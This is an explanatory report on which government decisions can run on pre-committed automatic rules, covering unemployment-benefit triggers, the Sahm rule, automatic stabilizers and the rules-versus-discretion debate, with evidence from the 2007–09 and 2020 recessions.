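# Which government decisions can safely run on pre-committed automatic rules

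## What an automatic rule is and why governments bind themselves

An automatic rule is a decision procedure that a government fixes in advance and then applies to stated inputs without a new human choice. For example, an American worker who loses a job through no fault of their own and has earned enough in the recent past can claim weekly unemployment benefits because state law already provides for them. The average payment was $464 a week in fiscal year 2025, and most states pay for up to 26 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026). Legislators don't vote on individual claims, so spending rises automatically when layoffs rise.

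Extra help in a recession has usually required a new law. Congress has passed temporary additions to unemployment benefit nine times since 1958, and each one needed its own bill and enough votes to pass. Boushey, Nunn and colleagues point out in *The Damage Done by Recessions and How to Respond* that the 2007–09 recession was already 14 months old when its largest stimulus law, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, took effect in February 2009. Under this approach, called discretion, officials or lawmakers decide each case as it arises.

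Governments can set policy levers such as tax rates, benefits, interest rates and lending facilities. Whether a government can safely leave one of them to an automatic rule depends a good deal on how it builds the rule.

### The parts of a rule

Every automatic rule needs an indicator, the quantity being measured, and a threshold or formula that turns the measurement into an action. It also needs a delivery system to carry out the action, an end condition to stop it, and someone who can suspend the rule.

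The American Extended Benefits programme, which dates from 1970, has all five. It adds up to 13 or 20 weeks of payments for people who have used up their regular benefit. The Department of Labor's regulatory notice *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2014) sets out the mechanics. The basic indicator is the insured unemployment rate, which is unemployment claims over the latest 13 weeks as a share of the jobs that the insurance covers. Payments start in a state when that rate is at least 5 per cent and at least 120 per cent of its average in the same weeks of the two previous years. The states run the whole benefit system and send out the money within federal guidelines, as the Congressional Budget Office's *Unemployment Compensation and Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2026) explains. Payments end when the state no longer passes the test, though each "on" or "off" period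 must last at least 13 weeks. Congress has the power to suspend or rewrite the rule.

Suppose a state's rate is 5.4 per cent, after 3.6 and 4.0 per cent in the previous two years. That is 142 per cent of the earlier average, so payments start. If the rate is still 5.4 per cent a year later, the comparison rates are 4.0 and 5.4 per cent, the ratio drops to 115 per cent, and payments stop even though unemployment has not fallen. In December 2010 Congress temporarily let states compare with three earlier years. In this example, that brings the 3.6 per cent back into the average, and the state qualifies again.

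### Four kinds of rule

Automatic stabilizers are the oldest and least visible kind of automatic rule. They are taxes and benefits, such as income tax and food assistance, that support incomes in a downturn and restrain them in a boom through their normal operation. The indicator is each household's own income, so nobody has to declare a recession before the money moves. *Economic Downturns* (2025), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, notes that legislators mostly created these programmes for other reasons, such as raising revenue or feeding people.

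A triggered programme is written into law but stays dormant until an indicator crosses a threshold. Extended Benefits is one example, and it was not payable in any state in fiscal year 2025. American writers often call such programmes automatic stabilizers too, but the economist Olivier Blanchard prefers "quasi-automatic", according to *Lessons for Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers from the Great Recession* (Dynan and Elmendorf, 2025). The difference matters because a triggered programme can work only as well as the indicator that activates it.

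Other rules bind the lawmakers who have to carry them out. A fiscal rule is a lasting numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt, spending or revenue. Nearly all American states must aim to balance their budgets every year, which leaves them little room to spend more in a recession, when their revenue falls.

Finally, some formulas decide individual cases. Britain's Universal Credit, a monthly payment to people on low incomes, shrinks by 55 pence for every pound a claimant earns, and the benefits department takes the earnings from the tax authority's real-time data. The kinds overlap, since Universal Credit also works as a stabilizer. Canada's unemployment insurance combines them even more closely. Every month officials calculate a three-month average unemployment rate for each of 62 regions, which determines how many hours a claimant there must have worked to qualify, how much they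 receive and for how long.

### Fixed formulas and AI systems

All of these rules are fixed formulas, so anyone who has the text of the rule and the inputs can compute the output beforehand, by hand if necessary. An AI system's developers choose an objective and the training data, and the system derives from the data its own way of turning inputs into outputs. Nobody can work out what it will do in a given case without running it.

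European law draws a similar line. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, distinguish AI by its capacity to infer how to produce an output, and exclude software that only executes rules written by people. The guidelines add that a system that keeps learning in use may give different results for the same inputs. Some borderline classifications are awkward. The guidelines exclude established methods such as linear and logistic regression, although statisticians fit those to data, and include older "expert systems" that reason from knowledge specialists entered by hand. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary, criticized the examples in the draft version for having no obvious logic.

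Predictability is the more useful test for someone deciding whether to hand a policy decision over to a rule. By that test, a regression with published coefficients counts as a fixed formula, but a large neural network does not. Even if its developers freeze it so that it returns the same answer every time, no one can tell from its internal numbers how it will treat an untested input. The evidence from the two recessions described next concerns only fixed formulas.

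### Two recessions and two kinds of shock

The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without raising inflation. In a slump, the gap shows up as idle workers and machines. In an overheated economy, people try to buy more than producers can supply, and prices rise. Dynan and Elmendorf use the common rule of thumb that each additional percentage point of unemployment goes with about 2 per cent less output.

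A demand shock is a sudden change in how much people want to buy, and a supply shock is a sudden change in how much can be produced. A bad shock of either kind raises unemployment, but the two need different responses. Public spending can put idle people back to work with little inflation after a fall in demand, but after a fall in supply it also pushes up prices. Blanchard estimates that demand shocks account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in unemployment over two years. A rule tied to the unemployment rate will therefore mostly respond to demand shocks, as intended, but will sometimes respond to supply shocks.

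The first of the two recessions began in December 2007 and lasted 18 months, according to *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates American recessions. It grew out of weakness in housing and finance and was mainly a collapse in demand. Output fell by 4.1 per cent, and unemployment peaked at 10 per cent in October 2009 and did not fall below 5 per cent again until late 2016. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut its interest rate almost to zero and could cut no further. Congress enacted stimulus worth about 11 per cent of a year's output, and built-in stabilizers added roughly another 7 per cent to deficits between 2009 and 2012. From 2011 the support shrank while unemployment was still high.

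The pandemic recession of 2020 lasted two months, from February to April. It ended the longest American expansion on record, according to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020* (2020). Unemployment reached 14.7 per cent in April, according to Labor Department data cited in IndustryWeek's *Coronavirus Recession Began in February, Trade Group Says* (2020). Closed workplaces reduced supply, while customers who were afraid or stuck at home reduced demand. Between March 2020 and March 2021 Congress passed six relief and stimulus acts worth about 23 per cent of a year's output, more than ten times what the built-in stabilizers contributed. Inflation then rose to its highest level in four decades, and economists still dispute how much of the rise the spending caused.

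### Why bind in advance

The most obvious reason governments bind themselves to automatic rules is to avoid delay. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* shows that the committee declared on 1 December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier. Diebold (2020) noted in *Fastest-Ever NBER Recession Dating* that the committee took four months to declare the 2020 recession, the shortest lag since 1980. These lags somewhat overstate the problem, because the committee keeps a historical record and waits until it is sure. Before the December 2008 announcement, Congress had already sent payments to households under an act passed that February.

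Lawmakers misjudged the size of the fall in output. When the committee announced the recession, official estimates still put output in the first half of 2008 above its level at the end of 2007, according to a commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center. The first estimate for the last quarter of 2008 showed output shrinking at an annual rate of about 3 per cent, which was later revised to more than 8 per cent. Congress had designed the 2009 act before even that first estimate came out, and the act proved too small. If a rule ties payments to an indicator, they can grow as worse figures come in, without a second vote.

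Short-term politics adds to the delay. Boushey and colleagues describe governments that turned to austerity after 2010, well before textbook economics would advise it. They also describe opponents of big government who may resist even useful stimulus because they doubt it will end. They argue that legislators should find it easier to agree before a recession, when none of them knows whose constituents it will hit. That is plausible, but Dynan and Elmendorf observe that politicians also like to be seen acting and to get the credit. This gives them a reason never to enact an automatic trigger.

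Both reasons depend on officials being slow, ill-informed or self-interested. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even well-meaning officials who understand the economy and make the best choice at every moment can end up with a worse result than officials who are bound by rules. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose, using numbers invented here, that a family would gain 10 from living by the river, floods there would cost it 30, and a levee that prevents the damage would cost the public 20.

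1. The government announces that it will build no levee. If the family believes this, it stays on high ground and nobody loses anything.
2. If the family builds by the river all the same, the government must choose between damage of 30 and a levee at 20. The levee is now the better choice.
3. The family can work this out in advance, so it builds. It gains 10, the public pays 20, and society is 10 worse off.

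No one made a mistake at any step. A law against building on the plain would have prevented the loss by removing the choice in step 2.

Kydland and Prescott's main case is inflation. They write unemployment as u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*, where x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expected, u* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant, so only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment. Suppose λ is 1, u* is 5 and society's loss is x² + 4u. If a policymaker takes expectations as given, raising inflation reduces the loss from unemployment by 4 per point and increases the loss from inflation by 2x per point, so the best choice is inflation of 2. The public anticipates this and expects 2, so unemployment stays at 5 and the loss is 24. Under a binding rule of zero inflation, unemployment is also 5 but the loss is 20. A promise of zero inflation would not hold without a binding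 rule, because once people believed it, the policymaker could cut unemployment to 3 and the loss to 16 by choosing inflation of 2.

This result changed the debate over monetary rules. Fischer wrote in 1988 that, until 1977, advocates of such rules could not answer the objection that officials with discretion could simply adopt any good policy. Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the result holds even in a society of identical households, so it does not depend on clashing interests.

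Kydland and Prescott's argument applies mainly where people act today on what they expect the government to do later, as with flood relief, inflation or bank rescues. It gives much less reason to automate a recession payment, where the main reason for automating is to avoid delay. Kydland and Prescott thought active stabilization dangerous given what economists then knew, and preferred constant tax rates and steady growth of the money supply. They also wanted rules simple enough that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them, and a fixed formula meets that condition far more easily than an AI system does.

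### What no rule foresees

A long-standing objection to automatic rules is that nobody can write a rule for every event. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, imagine a river that almost never floods but one year destroys the homes of people who had not ignored any warning. A strict ban on relief would leave them without government help. Kydland and Prescott partly conceded the point when they suggested making rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations", since somebody then has to decide what counts as an emergency.

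March 2020 is the best real case against automatic rules. Lawmakers could see that much of the economy was about to close before any official statistics showed it, and they acted sooner than a trigger tied to unemployment would have. Discretion also lets lawmakers fit the help to the damage, as the mortgage programmes did after 2008. But the fit can be poor, as when the main relief act of March 2020 raised some workers' unemployment pay well above their old wages.

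A rule can allow for more circumstances, for instance by capping flood relief at 10 per cent of a home's value wherever it stands, but every added provision makes the rule harder to follow. Buol and Vaughan also point out that an official who is independent of politics and known for keeping promises may not need a rule. American bank supervision combines rules with discretion. Under a 1991 law, supervisors use their own judgement while a bank's capital, the owners' stake, stays above set thresholds, and must take prescribed actions if it falls below them.

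## Taxes and benefits that respond without any decision

Automatic stabilizers protect a household when its pay falls. It owes less tax, and if its pay falls far enough, it can claim benefits. Fixed formulas set both amounts.

### One lost wage

A hypothetical American worker in March 2020 earns $900 a week, pays $180 in tax and takes home $720. After a layoff, the worker no longer owes the $180 and can claim unemployment benefit, which averaged $378 a week that month, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *CARES Act Measures Strengthening Unemployment Insurance Should Continue While Need Remains*. Assuming for simplicity that the benefit is untaxed, the household's take-home income falls from $720 to $378. The household loses $900 in wages but only $342 in take-home income, so taxes and benefits absorb 62 per cent of the loss. If it also qualifies for $60 a week in food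 assistance, the share rises to 69 per cent.

Most of this protection comes from the unemployment benefit, which varies widely by state. Without food assistance, the same worker would recover 43 per cent of the loss at Louisiana's average payment of $211, and 82 per cent at the Massachusetts average of $557. A self-employed person with the same income and no right to the benefit gets only the tax relief, which covers 20 per cent of the loss.

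When people keep their jobs but lose some pay, a progressive income tax offsets more of the loss than a flat tax does. Its rates rise with income, so the last dollars earned are taxed at the highest rate. Suppose the worker loses $100 a week of overtime pay that was taxed at 25 per cent. Take-home pay falls by $75. Under a flat tax of 20 per cent, which would raise the same $180, it would fall by $80.

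### The size of the stabilizers in two crises

The government pays for whatever the household recovers, so one way to measure the stabilizers is by how much they add to the deficit. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates how tax revenue moves with the output gap, and how spending on unemployment insurance, food assistance and Medicaid (health care for people on low incomes) moves with unemployment. Both effects are zero by definition when the economy runs at its sustainable level, as CBO's *Effects of Automatic Stabilizers on the Federal Budget* (2024) explains. In a boom, the stabilizers reduce the deficit. CBO projected that output would be 1 per cent above the sustainable level in 2024 and estimated that the stabilizers would reduce that year's deficit by $124 billion.

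In fiscal years 2009 to 2012, automatic stabilizers cut revenue by about $600 billion and raised spending by about $500 billion, according to the CBO figures that Dynan and Elmendorf report. The total of $1.1 trillion was 7 per cent of a year's pre-crisis output. In 2020 and 2021 the total was only about $450 billion, or 2 per cent, a small fraction of what Congress voted for relief.

Much of the difference comes from how long each slump lasted. CBO's *Automatic Stabilizers in the Federal Budget* (2022) gives earlier estimates year by year:

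| Fiscal year | Output below potential (%) | Unemployment above its normal rate (points) | Added to the deficit (% of potential output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 2010 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 2011 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 2012 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 2020 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 2021 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

In the second quarter of 2020 output was 11 per cent below potential, but it recovered so fast that the year as a whole looks milder than 2009. On these estimates the stabilizers added 3.7 per cent of output in 2009–10 and 2.9 per cent in 2020–21. The rest of the difference between the two episodes built up in 2011 and 2012, while the earlier slump continued. The stabilizers provided roughly another $700 billion between 2013 and 2017, when most policymakers were no longer pursuing stimulus.

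Accounting also explains some of it. CBO treats the extra unemployment benefits of 2020 and 2021 as legislation, because Congress had just voted for them. Larrimore, Mortenson and Splinter (2023) put total unemployment insurance payments at $565 billion in 2020 and $314 billion in 2021, compared with $152 billion in 2010. CBO estimated in 2022 that the stabilizers added only about $154 billion of spending over the two pandemic years, across all three programmes. Much of the pandemic money therefore went out through an existing automatic programme, in amounts that lawmakers had just set. That money also supported incomes and spending, which probably reduced the stabilizers' automatic response.

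These figures are all uncertain. The 2022 estimates put the stabilizers' contribution in 2020–21 at about $634 billion, but the later estimate was $450 billion. Such estimates are bound to change because they depend on potential output, which nobody can observe directly. CBO also leaves out most of the swing in taxes on stock-market gains, because that swing doesn't follow the business cycle regularly enough.

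### Europe and the United States compared

Budget totals don't show how well the system protects households. For that, economists use the share of a loss absorbed, the same measure as in the example of the $900 wage:

share absorbed = 1 − (fall in disposable income ÷ fall in market income)

Market income is what a household receives before taxes and benefits, and disposable income is what it has afterwards. *Automatic stabilizers and economic crisis* (Dolls, Fuest and Peichl, 2012) calculates the share of a fall in market income that taxes and benefits absorb before it reaches disposable income, for the EU and the United States. It uses microsimulation, in which a computer model applies each country's tax and benefit rules to a representative sample of households before and after a hypothetical shock. The paper models two shocks, one in which every household's market income falls by 5 per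 cent and one in which unemployment rises until total market income has fallen by the same percentage.

When everyone's income fell, the European systems absorbed 38 per cent of the loss and the American system 32 per cent. That gap is smaller than Europe's reputation for greater generosity would suggest, mainly because of income tax. When unemployment rose instead, the gap widened to 47 per cent against 34 per cent, because European benefits replace more of a lost wage.

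Protecting a family's income does not always change its spending, because a family with savings may keep spending through a bad year whatever the government does. Dolls and colleagues assumed that only households unable to borrow or draw on savings cut back. Under that assumption, they estimated that the stabilizers prevented a fall in demand worth up to 30 per cent of the shock in the EU and up to 20 per cent in the United States.

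The method captures only the effect immediately after the shock, before people change their behaviour or lower spending causes further job losses. It also assumes that everyone entitled to a benefit receives it, which was far from true in America in 2020. Other methods give different levels. *How effective are automatic fiscal stabilisers in the OECD countries?* (Maravalle and Rawdanowicz, 2020) used national accounts and found that stabilizers in 23 countries offset around 60 per cent of a fall in household income on average. Comparing countries within one study is therefore safer than relying on any single percentage.

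*Monetary compensation schemes during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Christl, De Poli and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar model to all 27 EU countries. It uses labour-force data to reproduce who lost work in 2020, in which industries, for how many months and for what share of their hours. Market income fell by 6.1 per cent, but disposable income fell by only 1.5 per cent. Taxes and benefits absorbed 74.4 per cent of the loss, ranging from 48 per cent in Malta to 95 per cent in Denmark. The poorest fifth of households lost a larger share of their market income than the richest fifth, but a smaller share of their disposable income.

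Only part of this protection came from automatic rules. Half of it, 37.4 points, came from schemes that paid employees for hours their employers had cut, or compensated the self-employed. Governments created some of these schemes in 2020 and enlarged others. Subtracting them leaves a share of 37 per cent, about what Dolls and colleagues found for a general fall in income. The subtraction is rough because, without the schemes, other benefits would have covered some of the gap.

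Governments can also weaken automatic stabilizers through new tax and benefit decisions. In *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization*, Dolls, Fuest and colleagues measured the combined effect of these decisions and the automatic response. On that measure, the share of income shocks absorbed in the euro zone fell from 48 per cent in 2008 to 24 per cent in 2011. In some of the worst-hit countries, the share was negative in some years, meaning that the tax and benefit system increased households' losses.

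### Where delivery broke down in 2020

When wages fall, employers withhold less income tax, so most employees get the reduction without applying for it. But unemployment benefits require a claim, which a state office has to process. Carol Harris of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) said in an interview that one state had told GAO it received about 28,000 claims in the month before the pandemic and 577,000 in the pandemic's first month. States were paying 14 per cent of all claims by the end of March 2020 and 47 per cent by the end of April, according to The Century Foundation, a think tank.

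Under the federal standard, states should pay 87 per cent of first unemployment claims within 14 to 21 days. They paid 85.8 per cent on time in 2019 but only 65.5 per cent in 2020, according to Labor Department data in Bloomberg Law's *States Seek Cure for Unemployment Systems Socked by Pandemic*. In Wisconsin, 96,000 claims were still held up in mid-October by missing information or other problems. The entitlement was automatic, but each disputed claim needed an official's decision. A report on 12 states blamed the backlog partly on short staffing and partly on antiquated computers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report chronicles missteps by state unemployment agencies* (2021).

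Many states were running unemployment benefit systems from the 1970s and 1980s, and 32 of 53 states and territories still relied on outdated ones in December 2021, GAO reports. Congress meant its temporary supplement to raise the average worker's benefit to their old wage, and 47 Republican senators voted to cap each person's benefit at previous earnings. But states said they would need six to eight months to set up such a cap, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2020), and Reuters' *Aging tech means raises for some Americans who lose jobs* (2020) reported that the old mainframes could not calculate a different payment for each worker. So Congress settled on a flat $600 a week for everyone.

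With that supplement, the worker who had earned $900 a week would have received $978. Someone who had earned $400 a week and qualified for a $200 state benefit would have doubled their income. Dynan and Elmendorf cite research finding that the larger benefits raised unemployment and slowed people's return to work.

Other people got nothing from the regular system, which generally excludes the self-employed and many gig workers. Congress created a separate temporary programme for them, but states had to rebuild more of their software to run it. CNN reported that when 29 states were already paying the $600 supplement, only Rhode Island, Louisiana and Texas had started the new programme. The share of unemployed workers who received benefits had already been shrinking before the pandemic, according to GAO.

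The result was uneven. *Earnings Shocks and Stabilization During COVID-19* (Larrimore, Mortenson and Splinter, 2021) used tax records to trace individual workers' annual earnings. It found that most workers whose earnings fell sharply received no unemployment insurance, while more than half of those who did receive it in 2020 recovered everything they had lost. Payment errors, which include fraud as well as honest mistakes, also grew. The Labor Department estimates that they rose from 9.2 per cent of payments in fiscal year 2020 to 18.9 per cent, or $78.1 billion, in fiscal year 2021, according to GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2022).

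### How state budgets offset federal help

American state governments take back some of the support. State tax bills fall in a recession too, which helps residents, but states have balanced-budget requirements and must make up the lost revenue. If $40 of the worker's $180 in weekly tax went to the state, the worker no longer owes that $40, and the state must find it by spending less, perhaps on a school's payroll, or by taxing someone more.

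After 2008, states closed their budget gaps mainly by cutting education, health care and staff pay, according to Boushey and colleagues. The balanced-budget requirement, itself an automatic rule, was working against the automatic support from taxes and benefits. Dynan and Elmendorf write that state and local governments tend to buy less in bad times, and that this has more than cancelled out the stabilizing effect of their taxes. CBO's totals cover only the federal budget, so they overstate how much support the economy gets from all levels of government together.

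### Why they draw little dispute, and what they cannot do

These rules cause little argument, even though they moved over a trillion dollars after 2008. One likely reason is that the money moves in small amounts to or from individual households as their circumstances change. Lawmakers never have to vote on the total, whereas a stimulus bill of the same size has a widely reported price and draws opposition.

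The payments also end without a vote, because a worker who finds a job stops claiming and starts paying tax again. By contrast, Congress tied its extra benefits in 2020 and 2021 to calendar dates, which it had to keep extending. Romer and Romer, whom Dynan and Elmendorf quote, pointed out that people buying insurance against a pandemic would want it to last as long as the pandemic did. Although the payments end on their own, CBO estimates that the stabilizers added an average of 0.4 per cent of potential output a year to federal deficits from 1974 to 2023, mainly because of seven recessions.

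Because legislators designed these taxes and benefits mainly for other purposes, changing them to fight recessions would interfere with those purposes. Dynan and Elmendorf therefore assume that stronger stabilization would need new programmes, such as triggered payments.

The more serious limit is that a tax or benefit formula responds only to the losses its drafters wrote into it, mainly lost earnings and lost jobs. In 2008 the formulas could not fix the mortgage market. In 2020 the American rules provided no payment for a self-employed barber whose shop had to close, and many European governments had to create or expand support for people who still had a job but no work to do. Lower tax bills and ordinary benefits eased some of these losses, but governments had to make a new decision each time to direct help at the particular harm.

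## Choosing the indicator and threshold that start and stop a programme

Lawmakers who write a triggered programme have to choose an indicator, a threshold at which funding starts and a condition that stops it. After 2008, the choice of stopping condition would have mattered more than the choice of starting condition. All the triggers compared here are fixed formulas.

### Early starts and false alarms

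Economic figures are noisy, especially when first published. A small rise in unemployment may be the beginning of a recession or a quirk of one month's survey. A low threshold starts payments early in a recession, but sometimes starts them when no recession is coming. A high threshold avoids most of those mistakes, but delays payments while more people lose their jobs. Dynan and Elmendorf call this trade-off unavoidable.

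In late 2007, at the start of the 2007–09 recession, the economist Martin Feldstein suggested that Congress enact a stimulus at once but have it begin only if payroll employment fell over a three-month period. Douglas Elmendorf and Jason Furman compared that rule with a stricter version, which waits until the three-month change has been negative for three months in a row. On past data, the stricter version avoided some very short bursts of stimulus but started later in real recessions.

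The cost of a false alarm depends on the programme it starts. Extra weeks of unemployment benefit go only to people who are still out of work, so an unnecessary extension is fairly cheap. A cheque to every adult costs the same whether or not a recession follows. GAO likewise concludes that no single trigger suits every programme.

### Payrolls, unemployment and output

A good indicator is timely, covers the whole economy and measures it accurately, with few later revisions. It should also track spare capacity, meaning idle workers and machines, so that it responds more to falls in demand than to falls in supply. And the people who gain or lose from the result should not be able to move it. The three obvious candidates compare as follows, mostly on Dynan and Elmendorf's assessment:

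| | Payroll employment | Unemployment rate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | Early the next month | Early the next month | Quarterly, with a longer lag |
| Breadth | Most employees, but not the self-employed | Everyone working or looking for work | The whole economy |
| Revisions | Often large | Small | Substantial |
| Link to spare capacity | Indirect, because it also moves with the size of the workforce | Direct, but it misses people who stop looking | Weak, because it moves with supply as much as with demand |

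The unemployment rate is the best indicator, though it can mislead when people leave the workforce. In November 2026 American payrolls shrank by 6,000, yet unemployment was 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell by a tenth of a point that month because thousands of people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million in a year. One economist whom Rainey quotes still called the jobs report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want a job already have one.

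The same report shows why payrolls are an unreliable trigger. The Bureau cut its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). September's gain alone fell from 60,000 to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). Feldstein's rule would still have stayed off, because payrolls grew by 141,000 over the three months.

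GAO has proposed a different labour-market measure for Medicaid, which the federal government and the states pay for together. Under its formula, federal support would rise when the share of the population in work had fallen from a year earlier in at least 26 states, for two months in a row. That measure counts people who give up looking for work, but it also falls as a population ages, even without a recession.

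Forecasts and financial markets give earlier warning, but they are less reliable. According to Boushey and colleagues, no major official forecast in early 2019 showed the American economy contracting in the next ten years. A recession began in February 2020. Nobody could have forecast the pandemic, but economists have a poor record of predicting ordinary recessions too. Market indicators, such as the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, produce more false alarms than unemployment does.

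A governor cannot easily manipulate the national unemployment rate, because it comes from a federal survey of households. The insured unemployment rate used in Extended Benefits is easier to manipulate because it counts claims. A state that makes benefits harder to get lowers this rate, which makes Extended Benefits less likely to start for its residents.

### The Sahm rule

The best-known trigger comes from an economist then at the Federal Reserve. Claudia Sahm, in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, proposed in 2019 that the government send a payment to every adult when unemployment has risen by a set amount:

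gap = u − m, with payments starting when the gap is at least 0.50 percentage points

Here u is the average of the latest three monthly unemployment rates, and m is the lowest such three-month average in the previous 12 months. The rates as first published in 2024 give these results:

| Month (2024) | Unemployment (%) | Three-month average, u | Lowest in previous 12 months, m | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
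| June | 4.1 | 4.00 | 3.57 | 0.43 |
| July | 4.3 | 4.13 | 3.60 | 0.53 |
| August | 4.2 | 4.20 | 3.63 | 0.57 |
| September | 4.1 | 4.20 | 3.70 | 0.50 |
| October | 4.1 | 4.13 | 3.70 | 0.43 |

In July 2024 the latest three unemployment rates were 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 per cent, so the average was 4.13 and the rule would have started payments. In September the average was the same as in August, but the gap between it and the 12-month low narrowed because the low figures from the summer of 2023 were no longer included. If unemployment rises to 10 per cent and stays there, the gap eventually returns to zero. The rule detects a rise in unemployment, so it can be used to start a programme but not to decide when to end it.

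Sahm chose a change over a fixed level because the unemployment rate of a healthy economy drifts. CBO's estimate of it was 6.2 per cent in 1978 and 4.6 per cent in 2019. The three-month average smooths out freak months. Boushey and colleagues compared the rule with two simpler ones, a rise in unemployment of more than half a point in six months and a rule based on falling output. These are the dates on which newly published figures would have turned each one on:

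| Recession began | Six-month rise | Sahm rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1973 | February 1974 | April 1974 | January 1975 |
| July 1981 | November 1981 | December 1981 | April 1982 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | July 2001 | Never |
| December 2007 | June 2008 | May 2008 | January 2009 |

The six-month rule would also have triggered in 1976, 1992 and 2003, just after recessions had ended, and in 1986 because of a jump in unemployment that later revisions removed. The Sahm rule gave none of those false alarms. Its only earlier one after the Second World War came in 1959, six months before a recession began.

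In 2024, the gap stayed at or above the threshold for three months, but no recession followed. One explanation is that the supply of workers was growing. Unemployment can rise without many layoffs if people start looking for work faster than employers hire them. FXStreet's *The Sahm Rule signal* (2024), published just before the gap reached the threshold, asked whether the recovery in the workforce after the pandemic was distorting the rule. If so, a payment designed to replace lost demand would have been the wrong response.

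Fortune (2025) partly credited the Federal Reserve's interest rate cuts. The cuts can't explain why the signal faded so quickly, because the first came in September 2024 and the gap was back below the threshold in October, too soon for lower rates to have affected hiring. They may still have prevented a later recession, in which case the alarm was not entirely false. A count of hits and misses can't distinguish a mistaken warning from one that policymakers acted on.

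Under Sahm's proposal, that crossing would have triggered payments of 0.7 per cent of a year's output, or roughly $200 billion. A threshold of 0.60 would have kept the rule off in 2024 and delayed the start of payments in 2008 by only one month, because unemployment jumped to 5.5 per cent in May 2008. But Sahm's 0.50 fitted the past just as well when she chose it, and there have been too few recessions to test either threshold properly.

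The rule nearly crossed its threshold again in late 2025. The gap was 0.43 in November, and an analyst told Fortune that one more month of unemployment at 4.6 per cent would be enough to trigger the rule. The gap then shrank, to 0.00 in September 2026, according to Sahm's *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* has no reading for October 2025, because a government shutdown had stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting the household survey. A law that depends on one monthly figure therefore needs to state what happens when that figure is missing.

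### Extended Benefits in two recessions

The basic test for Extended Benefits requires insured unemployment of at least 5 per cent and a sufficient rise over the two previous years. Since the 1990s federal law has also let each state adopt a second test based on total unemployment, which counts everyone looking for work. Under this second test, the state's three-month average rate must be at least 6.5 per cent and at least 110 per cent of the rate in the same months of either of the two previous years. If the rate reaches 8 per cent and the 110 per cent condition is also met, the maximum rises from 13 extra weeks of benefits to 20.

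Those levels were too high to help early in the 2007–09 recession. The Sahm rule would have turned on in April 2008, when average unemployment was 5.0 per cent, but the national average did not reach 6.5 per cent until the end of that year. GAO cites a study that also found that a Sahm-style trigger would start Extended Benefits earlier, while unemployment is still low but rising. In June 2008, when hardly any state qualified for Extended Benefits, Congress created a separate federal programme called Emergency Unemployment Compensation.

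Money was another obstacle, because states normally pay half the cost of Extended Benefits. Many had never adopted the total unemployment test. After the 2009 stimulus act temporarily moved the whole cost to the federal government, many states adopted the test, and most states were paying the benefit by the end of the year.

The look-back later ended benefits for people the programme was meant to help. By 2012 all the comparison years fell within the slump, even the third one that Congress had allowed. A state with 9 per cent unemployment needed a comparison year at about 8.2 per cent or lower, and many states no longer had one. Most of the states still paying Extended Benefits stopped during 2012, some with unemployment above 8 per cent.

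The start was less of a problem in 2020, because claims rose so fast that nearly every state had switched on Extended Benefits by the summer. But the programme only adds weeks of benefit, and people had more urgent needs in March 2020. A worker who lost a job that month and qualified for 26 weeks of regular benefit would not have needed an extension until September. Extended Benefits could not raise the weekly amount or pay the self-employed. Congress passed laws to do both, and also added 13 federally funded weeks, and later more, that did not depend on any state's unemployment rate. Many states switched Extended Benefits off from the autumn of 2020 as unemployment fell.

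A better threshold would have removed much of the need for an emergency programme in 2008, but not in 2020, when the gaps were in who could claim and how much they received.

### Conditions for stopping

Congress usually ends emergency help on a calendar date, regardless of the state of the economy. After 2008 it passed three separate acts to cut payroll taxes for two years, then let the cut expire at the end of 2012 with unemployment still near 8 per cent. Emergency Unemployment Compensation lapsed a year later when Congress failed to renew it, arguably too early, according to Boushey and colleagues. The larger unemployment benefits of the pandemic ended in September 2021. From October, the number of households reporting that they did not have enough to eat rose steadily, according to GAO. The timing is consistent with the expiry causing the rise but does not prove it.

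An end condition tied to an indicator would avoid this problem if lawmakers picked the right indicator. Feldstein suggested that stimulus could stop either when payrolls began to grow again or when they regained their pre-downturn level. After the 2007–09 recession, payrolls began to grow in early 2010, when unemployment was just under 10 per cent, but did not regain their old peak until 2014, so the second condition would have kept support going about four years longer. By comparison, the unemployment-based start rules in the table above differ by a month or two in that recession, and even the slow output rule lags by only nine months.

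Sahm's proposal ties later payments to how far unemployment remains above its starting point. The first payment goes out once the rule turns on. A second follows a year later only if unemployment has risen by at least 2 percentage points more. After the peak, payments shrink in line with the recovery:

share of first-year payment = (current rate − starting rate − 2) ÷ (peak rate − starting rate − 2)

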